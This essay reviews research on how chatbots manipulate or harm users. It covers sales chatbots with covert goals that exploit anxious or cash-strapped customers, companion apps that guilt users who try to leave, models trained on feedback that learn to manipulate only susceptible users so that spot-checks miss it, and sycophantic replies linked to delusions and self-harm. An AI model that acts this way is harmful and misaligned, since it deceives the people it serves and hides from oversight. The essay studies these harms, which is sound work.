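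*When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg, in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. The chatbot must therefore have misled nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly (30 of every 64). In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Greubel says that biased advice can mislead even people who would have decided very well on their own.

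Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. But in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, labels identifying manipulative tactics as they appeared greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. A general warning about motives may be harder to use than a label on a specific tactic, because it does not identify which sentence the investor should distrust.

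People also often follow AI advice when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. On each of several decisions, the agent argued honestly for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they were later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

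Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the habit of following an assistant may explain much of what happened to the physicians. Someone who has learned that an assistant is usually right saves time by agreeing with it, but this habit can mislead them if somebody changes the assistant's instructions.

### More tactics, but not more success

Sabour's team found no reliable benefit from adding psychological tactics to an AI system's hidden aim. This is some evidence against the view that manipulation depends on powerful techniques, as are the results of the much larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

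Participants first rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal in every conversation. In one condition, it was also told to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, it wasn't told to use these cues and was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and decided whether to commit to acting on it, first in principle and then with money.

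A control group read information cards, which were also one-sided, instead of talking to the model. Any extra change among those who talked to the model therefore came from something more than hearing only one side. But this comparison cannot show that manipulation caused the extra change, because a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer a person's objections. Comparing the two groups that talked to the model gives better evidence about the effect of the manipulative cues.

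The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but its effects varied between the three topics and between Britain, the United States and India. At least one part of the situation, the topic of conversation, therefore mattered. But these results are averages, so they do not show whether a person who is swayed about an investment is also swayed about a diet. The national differences may come from culture, experience with AI, or the kind of people who do paid online tasks in each country.

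Frequent manipulative cues did not reliably bring more success, possibly because obvious pressure puts some people off, which would cancel its effect on others. Another possible reason is that a model may use more cues when a person resists. Frequent cues would then appear in many conversations that failed, even if each cue helped slightly.

A third possibility is that people are swayed mainly by the information the AI gives them. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it offered. A detailed comparison that leaves out the subscription fee may mislead someone choosing a fitness tracker more easily than flattery would. Selecting facts to mislead people still bypasses their reasoning, since they cannot weigh what they never see, but it looks much like ordinary advice.

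Research on tailoring messages to the individual could show whether different people are open to different approaches, but the results conflict. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues found messages matched to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made little difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have defined personalisation differently.

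### Companions that resist a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers profit when users stay longer. The commercial aim can therefore be simply to keep users on the app, rather than to change a decision they make. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

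They had the language model GPT-4o play the user on the six most downloaded companion apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases, the companion's answer used one of six tactics:

- a protest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?")
- a hint at something the user would miss, such as a selfie
- a suggestion that the companion needed the user and would suffer alone
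- emotional pressure to answer a question before going
- a reply that carried on as if the user had not said goodbye
- a description of physically holding the user back, as part of a role-play

After four exchanges, the apps had little information about whether the user was lonely or easily led, so they were exploiting the moment of saying goodbye rather than a type of person. Devoted users may reach that moment more often. In three sets of chats between people and chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among the longest ones. Part of that increase comes from how De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells. They searched each conversation for 60 phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and a long conversation has more chances to contain one.

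In experiments with a representative sample of 3,300 American adults, manipulative AI replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple can be this large because people normally do very little after a goodbye. For example, if they normally sent one further message for every five goodbyes, 14 times as many would still be fewer than three per goodbye. That average could mean that nearly everyone sent two or three messages, or that one person in ten sent almost thirty and the rest sent none.

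People stayed out of curiosity in some cases and anger in others, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made participants see the app as more manipulative and made them keener to stop using it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. So people can recognise manipulation, resent it and still do some of what it was meant to make them do. A user might stay to tell the companion off, though his anger might also make him less likely to take its advice.

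### Whom the systems single out

The apps could use the same tactics on everyone who said goodbye, but a system that learns from its users may learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Even when manipulation won approval from only 2% of these users, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the other 98%.

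This selective manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. A model that manipulated everyone would lose approval from most users, while one that manipulated only the susceptible would gain their approval without losing anyone else's. An ordinary inspection could also miss the manipulation, because someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find only two with susceptible users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

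Because the users were simulated, this experiment shows what models can learn but not how many real people are like the 2%. It also shows how the trait view could be right about another system even if it is wrong about Sabour's advisers. If a chatbot learns to mislead only the most gullible users, its victims will be unusually gullible, even if a chatbot that targeted more people could have misled many others.

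In other cases, a company intends its chatbot to push customers towards a particular choice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 540 invented situations in which a customer asks a company's chatbot for advice. The researchers first established which of two options a model recommended by itself, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

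Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. The nine open-source models did so in 54% of replies when they had the goal and in 14% when they did not. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, pushed the option in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever its instructions.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models targeted vulnerable customers by changing one sentence in the customer's message. For example, an anxious customer wrote that she could not think straight, while a matched customer wrote that she felt calm. They counted how often a reply used what the customer had disclosed as a reason to accept the company's option, to decide at once or to stop asking other people. If, say, giving the model a sales goal raised the share of such replies by 18 percentage points for anxious customers and 11 points for calm ones, the targeting effect would be the difference, 7 points.

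| What the customer disclosed | Effect in nine open-source models | Effect in six closed models | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling very anxious | +6.7 points | +8.7 points | Promising emotional relief |
| Money extremely tight | +10.4 points | +9.0 points | Presenting the cost as a saving or an investment |
| Not understanding the subject | −3.4 points | −6.8 points | Flattery, or citing authority and other customers |
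| Nobody to talk it through with | 0.0 points | −0.6 points | Offering to be someone to rely on |

Anxiety and a shortage of money can both be temporary, so the models were mostly exploiting the customer's present state or circumstances, not a lasting trait. A model can also exploit a customer's confidence, for example by suggesting that someone who knows about cars can skip the inspection. The models evidently did this more than they exploited ignorance, so the negative figures do not mean that inexperienced customers were safe.

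Isolated people may still be at extra risk despite the zero for isolation, because a customer with nobody to talk her out of a purchase may be more likely to go through with it, even if the model never mentions her loneliness.

The models differed a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the study, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for money trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, was less likely to use a customer's finances to sell when the customer was short of money. In one reply, it advised such a customer not to pay for the seat selection it had instructions to sell. How often an anxious customer faces this kind of pressure therefore depends heavily on the model the company has chosen, and the customer may not know which model that is.

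The customer may not be able to recognise the pressure either. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to hide their goal, the open-source models stopped targeting anxious customers, but targeting of customers with money trouble continued. Two people read 50 replies that pushed an option and judged whether a hidden company goal lay behind each one. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and unlike an ordinary customer, they were looking for a hidden goal.

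Each of these conversations consisted of one message from an imaginary customer and one reply. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, while Sabour's team measured what people did. A single experiment would have to measure both to find out whether anxious people yield more often when a chatbot uses their anxiety against them.

### Small stakes and short conversations

The researchers in the human trials assigned people to advisers at random, so the large gaps they found are good evidence that the advisers' hidden aims changed what people preferred or chose. It is harder to judge how far this applies outside an experiment. Sabour's participants rated imaginary purchases, and no patient's treatment depended on the physicians' answers. People may check advice less carefully when a mistake has no consequences. They may also trust an adviser because a university provided it, just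 as Frenda's students may have signed a false statement partly to be agreeable.

Researchers are not allowed to seriously harm participants, which limits how high the stakes can be. Akbulut and colleagues included decisions about money partly as a compromise, to test whether people would act on their new beliefs at a small cost. Greubel and colleagues gave people a choice in which one fund was always better, so a wrong answer could not be explained by taste.

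People's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to the adviser's influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants make a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbot more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic (quicker to agree and flatter). Donations were about the same in all three groups. The chatbot may still have influenced individuals, by persuading some to give more and others to give less. But people who call a chatbot convincing have not necessarily followed its suggestions, just as Sabour's participants could call an adviser helpful after it had misled them.

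Most of these experiments also measured what an AI system can do when told to mislead people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) tested more ordinary advice with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, whether by its makers' design or by accident of training, and it favoured considerations that supported what people already leaned towards. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, a result that most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. The advice apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit, so the flattery did have an influence.

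The advice moved frequent AI users away from their initial leanings more than it moved other people. If using AI made people steadily more dependent on flattery, we would expect it to move them less. But frequent users may have differed from the others before they used a chatbot, and many of them probably use it for work. Asking for advice on a single decision is also very different from confiding in the same companion every night for six months.

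## Who is harmed in long relationships with chatbots

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who first turned to ChatGPT after a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced that she could reach him, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and deluded.

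Doctors were already treating her for depression, anxiety and attention deficit disorder. For the attention deficit disorder she took a stimulant, a kind of drug that occasionally brings on psychosis. She also said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". So she was not clearly a healthy person whom a chatbot made ill, although she had never been psychotic or manic before and understood how language models work.

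Antipsychotic drugs cleared the delusions, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it. Three months later she slept too little while travelling by air, and the delusions about her brother returned, along with a belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

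She had apparently been well for some time while taking the stimulant and talking to the chatbot, and she relapsed after losing sleep, which hints that sleep loss played a part. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic, and its protection may have taken a while to wear off. Both times she became ill, she was short of sleep, on a stimulant, off antipsychotics and deep in conversation with a chatbot. Because all four factors were present both times, nobody can say whether she would have relapsed after the flight without the chatbot, or whether enough sleep would have kept her well while she was using it.

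By the second episode, ChatGPT had also moved her from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The new model did not prevent the episode but may have made it milder, since she left hospital after three days. However, her doctors also knew by then which drug worked.

The causes may also have worsened one another. She spent the second sleepless night talking to the chatbot, which may have prolonged the state that made her vulnerable to it. Sleeplessness can also be an early symptom of mania, and her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes other users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and notes that lost sleep and withdrawal from people may come before the crisis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, which reports a different case, the clinicians thought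 the chatbot was one of several interacting causes, but not the main one.

### Collections of cases

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them, collects reports through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The most common reason for using the chatbot was companionship.

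The two kinds of report give very different pictures of who was harmed.

| What the report mentions | Person affected | Relative, partner or friend | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 44.9% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |

The gap in the first row is largely because relatives and friends answered a version of the form that didn't ask about past diagnoses. The 8.9% is only the share who happened to mention one, so the overall figure of 32.4% is probably too low. Their version did ask whether the person had withdrawn from other people, which may help explain why isolation appears so often in the second column.

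The two groups may also have described different kinds of episode. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it as harm, so second-hand reports may include more of the severe cases. Relatives may not know about an old diagnosis, so a sudden change can look to them like a first illness. Even the clinicians agreed poorly on which cases were first illnesses, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

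People also chose whether to report, and those who blame the chatbot are more likely to fill in the form than those who think the illness was coming anyway. Even the better figure, 54.7%, is hard to interpret unless we know how common psychiatric diagnoses are among chatbot users in general. If 20% of users had one, an earlier diagnosis would multiply the odds of appearing in this collection by nearly 5. If 35% did, it would multiply them by a little over 2.

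Changes to the product may have contributed to the harm. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But the number of users was also growing at the time, which could produce a similar cluster.

A Danish study of psychiatric records has nearly the opposite bias. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found them in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients had possibly been harmed, most often through worsened delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", since staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. He also says the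 study does not show that chatbots caused the harm. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance as company.

Everyone in the Danish study was a psychiatric patient, so it was bound to find harm among people with mental illness. It could have included a previously healthy person only if the harm was bad enough to bring them into care. The Human Line Project attracts people who want to report a chatbot, whatever their history. Someone who read only the Danish records would probably conclude that chatbots endanger the mentally ill, while someone who read only the relatives' reports would conclude that they endanger anyone.

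### What the chatbots wrote

Chat logs don't depend on what users remember. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. A language model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and its labels matched those of the majority of human judges on 78% of a sample. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for example by telling a user that an idea would be worth billions. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise to be sentient.

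When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became far more likely to express it within its next few messages, and the conversation then continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or the people most attached to the chatbot may have both talked longest and turned romantic. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in about 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

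Moore and colleagues studied logs from 19 users and included only logs that showed signs of delusion. Without logs from people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter others. Only four of the 19 gave their age or sex, so the study also reveals little about what sort of people they were.

But the logs make it possible to keep the user the same and change the chatbot. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users and had models write new replies. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief, 86% of the time. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 did so 16% of the time, and one version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, about 70%. These figures overstate the improvement, because the researchers had picked particularly bad stretches. When GPT-4o,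 which had written most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, it did so only 50% of the time. The fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure of the improvement, and still a large one.

Longer conversations were riskier. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. A company that tests its chatbot only in short conversations could miss some of the failures a devoted user will encounter.

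*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with simulated users and found an even wider gap between products. When these users expressed delusions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed them to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies, while four other models did so in 41% to 61%. With users who were distressed but not deluded, every model stayed below 6%. So a chatbot can seem safe with most unhappy people and still be dangerous to a few. Because simulated users cannot fall ill, the experiment does not show how many delusions a better chatbot would prevent.

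### How common the danger signs are

A company that can search all its chatbot's conversations can look for signs of harm without waiting for people to report it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, though some people belong to more than one.

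OpenAI warns that signs this rare are hard to count. Suppose that 500 in every million users are psychotic or manic, and that a detection system catches 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 4,000 of the others, that adds about 250 people. The system would then flag about 700 per million, or 0.07%, and more than a third of them would be neither psychotic nor manic.

OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users are having psychotic episodes or planning suicide would not measure harm even if they were exact. People had psychotic episodes and planned suicide long before chatbots existed, and some now talk to ChatGPT while they do. To measure harm, we would need to know how many more such people there are than there would have been without chatbots.

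Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in transcripts, using AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

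Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. They class vulnerability as an "amplifying factor", meaning that it does not disempower anyone by itself but may make disempowerment more likely. They define it by distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or social isolation, so their measure concerns a person's current state and situation more than a lasting trait. Conversations had the potential to disempower more often when the user seemed more vulnerable.

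This fits the idea of vulnerable periods, but the link may be partly an artefact. The same AI model rated both vulnerability and potential harm from the same transcript, and may have rated a conversation as more harmful because the user was in crisis. Topic may also explain part of the link, since people in distress are more likely to be discussing relationships than software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software.

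Two other amplifying factors, attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority, were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. Users also rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than usual, much as Sabour's participants called their manipulative advisers helpful.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

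Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He later suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a spiral requires any weakness in the user. The paper simulates a user who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The user is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe (they are) or dangerous, and at first considers both equally likely.

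1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, which are like news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is impartial, it picks one at random. If it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes one up if necessary.
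4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (60 divided by 40). Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic when she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1. That happens once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12, since 1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of conversations reach that point. With a chatbot that always flatters and is free to invent, about half do, and whether a conversation does depends on which opinion she voices first.

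Restricting a flattering chatbot to true facts reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. Suppose the chatbot picks whichever of two facts better supports what a user says. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can give her a misleading fact unless both point to the truth, so she hears one 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, she hears a misleading fact only when both point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time. While she is undecided, the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of what she hears will support that belief. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to take her past that point, even though all three are true.

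Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to estimate how often. She fell into catastrophic spirals much less often than a user who didn't know, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent facts, her risk began to fall once it flattered her in more than about 60% of replies, because she noticed the flattery. She found it harder to detect when the chatbot flattered her with carefully chosen truths.

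The claim that even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable needs some qualification. The first user is badly mistaken in believing that the chatbot is impartial, and most of the damage follows from that mistake. The second user doesn't make it, and a reasoner with correct assumptions can seldom be 99% sure of something false. Averaged over all the degrees of flattery she considers possible, this can happen in at most about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that a very small risk still matters when a billion people take it.

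All the simulated users of each kind were identical, so only luck determined which ones became deluded. This shows that a spiral can happen without a susceptible personality, but it doesn't show that Torres or anyone else lacked one. The model can easily include differences between people. For a user who starts out 90% sure of the truth to become deluded, misleading reports must outnumber accurate ones by 17 instead of 12, while someone prone to magical thinking may start much closer to delusion.

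The model also includes a kind of isolation from the start, because the simulated user hears about the world only from the chatbot. A relative with other sources of news would supply facts that did not depend on what the user had just said, which would weaken the loop.

### Companions and loneliness

A companion chatbot can also harm people without misleading them, for instance by taking the place of friends. Researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 244 of them also donated their chats. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described the chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats centred on emotional or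 social support. People may not realise how much they rely on a companion, or may not like to say.

Heavy chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, but people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. A single survey cannot establish the claim in Stanford HAI's headline that companions may make loneliness worse for vulnerable users, because unhappy people may seek more company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier account of the research, also found that people with few friends had lower well-being, but it found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed that link.

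Experiments can show whether the chatbot itself affects the outcome. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or cooler and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,026 British adults to one of five versions of the model and had them discuss either personal matters or politics with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

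The warm versions were more appealing at first, but most of that advantage faded within the month. People's attachment grew, however. They became sadder each week about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, which also left them wanting more AI companionship in future. A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations may have been useless rather than harmful.

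About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Some people would show that pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. One extra person showed the pattern for every 20 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, and one for every 12 who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political ones with a cool chatbot.

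Participants who already used AI heavily, liked the idea of a friendly chatbot, or were religious showed more attachment than others. People with poorer social lives found the conversations less engaging but still wanted more companionship from AI afterwards. These differences appeared with every kind of chatbot. In 104 tests, Kirk and colleagues found no group that reacted reliably more strongly than others to the combination of warmth and personal conversation. This resembles the invented example of the late-night caller, who raised everyone's risk without changing who was most at risk. But detecting that one group reacts somewhat more than another takes a very large sample, so lonely people might still react more strongly than others without the trial detecting it.

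Other trials have given similar results. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025, and participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants largely chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming.

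The trials are reassuring about ordinary people who talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. They provide less evidence about people who talk to an AI companion for hours every night, perhaps on an app that tries to keep them talking when they say goodbye.

### Whether isolation comes first

Many users were probably isolated before they started using a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey in which 90% of students who used a companion app were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. The app probably didn't cause all of that difference, since lonely people have an obvious reason to download one.

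But people can also become isolated after they start using a chatbot. Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, and 84% of the second-hand reports that Morrin and colleagues studied described isolation. Stanford HAI suggests a vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to a companion chatbot, see even less of other people and grow lonelier.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later, to try to establish whether heavy use or low well-being comes first. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Initial use did not directly predict well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later use. But people who were using the chatbot heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

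Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured later chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey. A man whose friends moved away in the spring might see fewer people and use the app more by the autumn, and the figures would look the same. The effect is also small. Their estimates imply that a large increase in use (one standard deviation) is associated with only about a 0.02 standard deviation drop in well-being through reduced contact. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not answer the second survey, possibly including those who had become happiest or most withdrawn.

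A better study would survey the same people every week about their chatbot use and their contact with friends. If contact with friends usually falls before chatbot use rises, isolation comes first. If chatbot use usually rises first, it is more likely to be displacing time with friends. Both could happen to the same person in different months, as the vicious circle implies.

### Telling exposed predisposition from new harm

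When psychosis follows chatbot use, the order of events doesn't establish what role the chatbot played. It might have hastened an illness that was coming anyway, set off an illness in a predisposed person who would otherwise have stayed well, or harmed someone with no predisposition. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish even that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

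Counting first episodes of psychosis across a whole population would help. If chatbots suddenly became popular in a region with 100 first episodes a year, they could have one of four effects.

| Effect of chatbots | First episodes in the first year | In later years | Who the extra patients are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | There are none |
| Bring 20 illnesses a year forward by 12 months | 120 | 100 | People who would soon have fallen ill |
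| Set off 20 illnesses a year in predisposed people | 120 | 120 | People with warning signs from before they used a chatbot |
| Cause 20 illnesses a year in people without a predisposition | 120 | 120 | People no different from other users |

A temporary rise would suggest that chatbots affected only when people fell ill. A lasting rise would suggest illness that would not otherwise have occurred, but researchers could not distinguish between the last two rows from the count alone. They would also need to record family history, past symptoms and habits such as magical thinking in a large group of people before they became heavy users. Asking people afterwards is much less reliable, as it was with converts and former cult members.

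Other things could raise the count, such as a new drug or doctors who have learned to look for AI-related delusions. Comparing users with non-users would not fully solve this, since people who are becoming ill may seek out a chatbot. A company could learn more by giving a new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its users first. If signs of psychosis became more common among them than among the rest, the new version would very likely be responsible. If the new cases came mainly from users who had been awake most of the night, whatever their history, that would suggest a temporary state, whereas cases mainly among users with earlier symptoms, however well they had slept, would suggest a predisposition.

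## Protecting a group, a moment or everyone

Nobody yet knows whether chatbots mainly harm people with a predisposition or people going through a bad period, but legislators and companies have had to decide whom to protect. Some of their measures protect a specific group, such as children. Others respond to a temporary state, such as a suicidal crisis. A few limit what a chatbot may do to any user.

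Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye with a plea to stay. A rule that protects a group might turn the pleas off for under-18s, while a rule that responds to a user's state might turn them off for someone who has just mentioned a death in the family. A general limit would remove them for everyone. If susceptibility is a lasting trait of a few people, that is a reason to prefer the group rule, but if it comes and goes, that is a reason to prefer one of the other two. The choice also depends on how many of the people harmed fall into each category.

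### Many people at a small risk

In 1984 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described two ways of preventing disease, which *The High-benefit Approach* summarises. The high-risk approach finds the people most likely to fall ill and treats them. The population approach lowers the risk for everyone, as tobacco control does. Rose pointed out that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but accounted for about half the cases because they had so many of the babies. Mothers aged 40 or over accounted for 13%. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives alcohol as another example, since moderate drinkers cause more of the total harm than heavy drinkers.

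The same could be true of companion apps. In an invented example, an app has a million users, 2% of whom belong to a recognisable high-risk group. Each member of the group has a 5% chance of serious harm over some period, and everyone else has an average chance of 0.3%. That means 1,000 cases in the group (5% of 20,000) and 2,940 among everyone else (0.3% of 980,000). A member of the group is nearly 17 times as likely to be harmed, but protecting only the group would address about a quarter of the 3,940 cases.

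Now suppose that a tenth of the others, 98,000 people, are in a bad period, with a 2% chance of harm. They account for 1,960 of the 2,940 cases. The company builds a detector that flags 80% of people in a bad period (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of people who are not in one unflagged (its specificity). It catches 1,568 of the 1,960 cases, but it also wrongly flags 44,100 people who are not in a bad period. Of the 122,500 people it flags altogether, nearly 99% would have come to no harm.

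Reaching people is not the same as protecting them, so the table supposes that each measure halves the risk of everyone it affects.

| Invented measure | Users affected | Cases expected among them | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the high-risk group | 20,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detect bad periods among the others | 122,500 | about 1,620 | about 810 |
| Limit manipulation for everyone | 1,000,000 | 3,940 | 1,970 |

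A general limit could be much weaker than the other measures and still prevent as many cases. It would match the detector here if it lowered everybody's risk by about a fifth.

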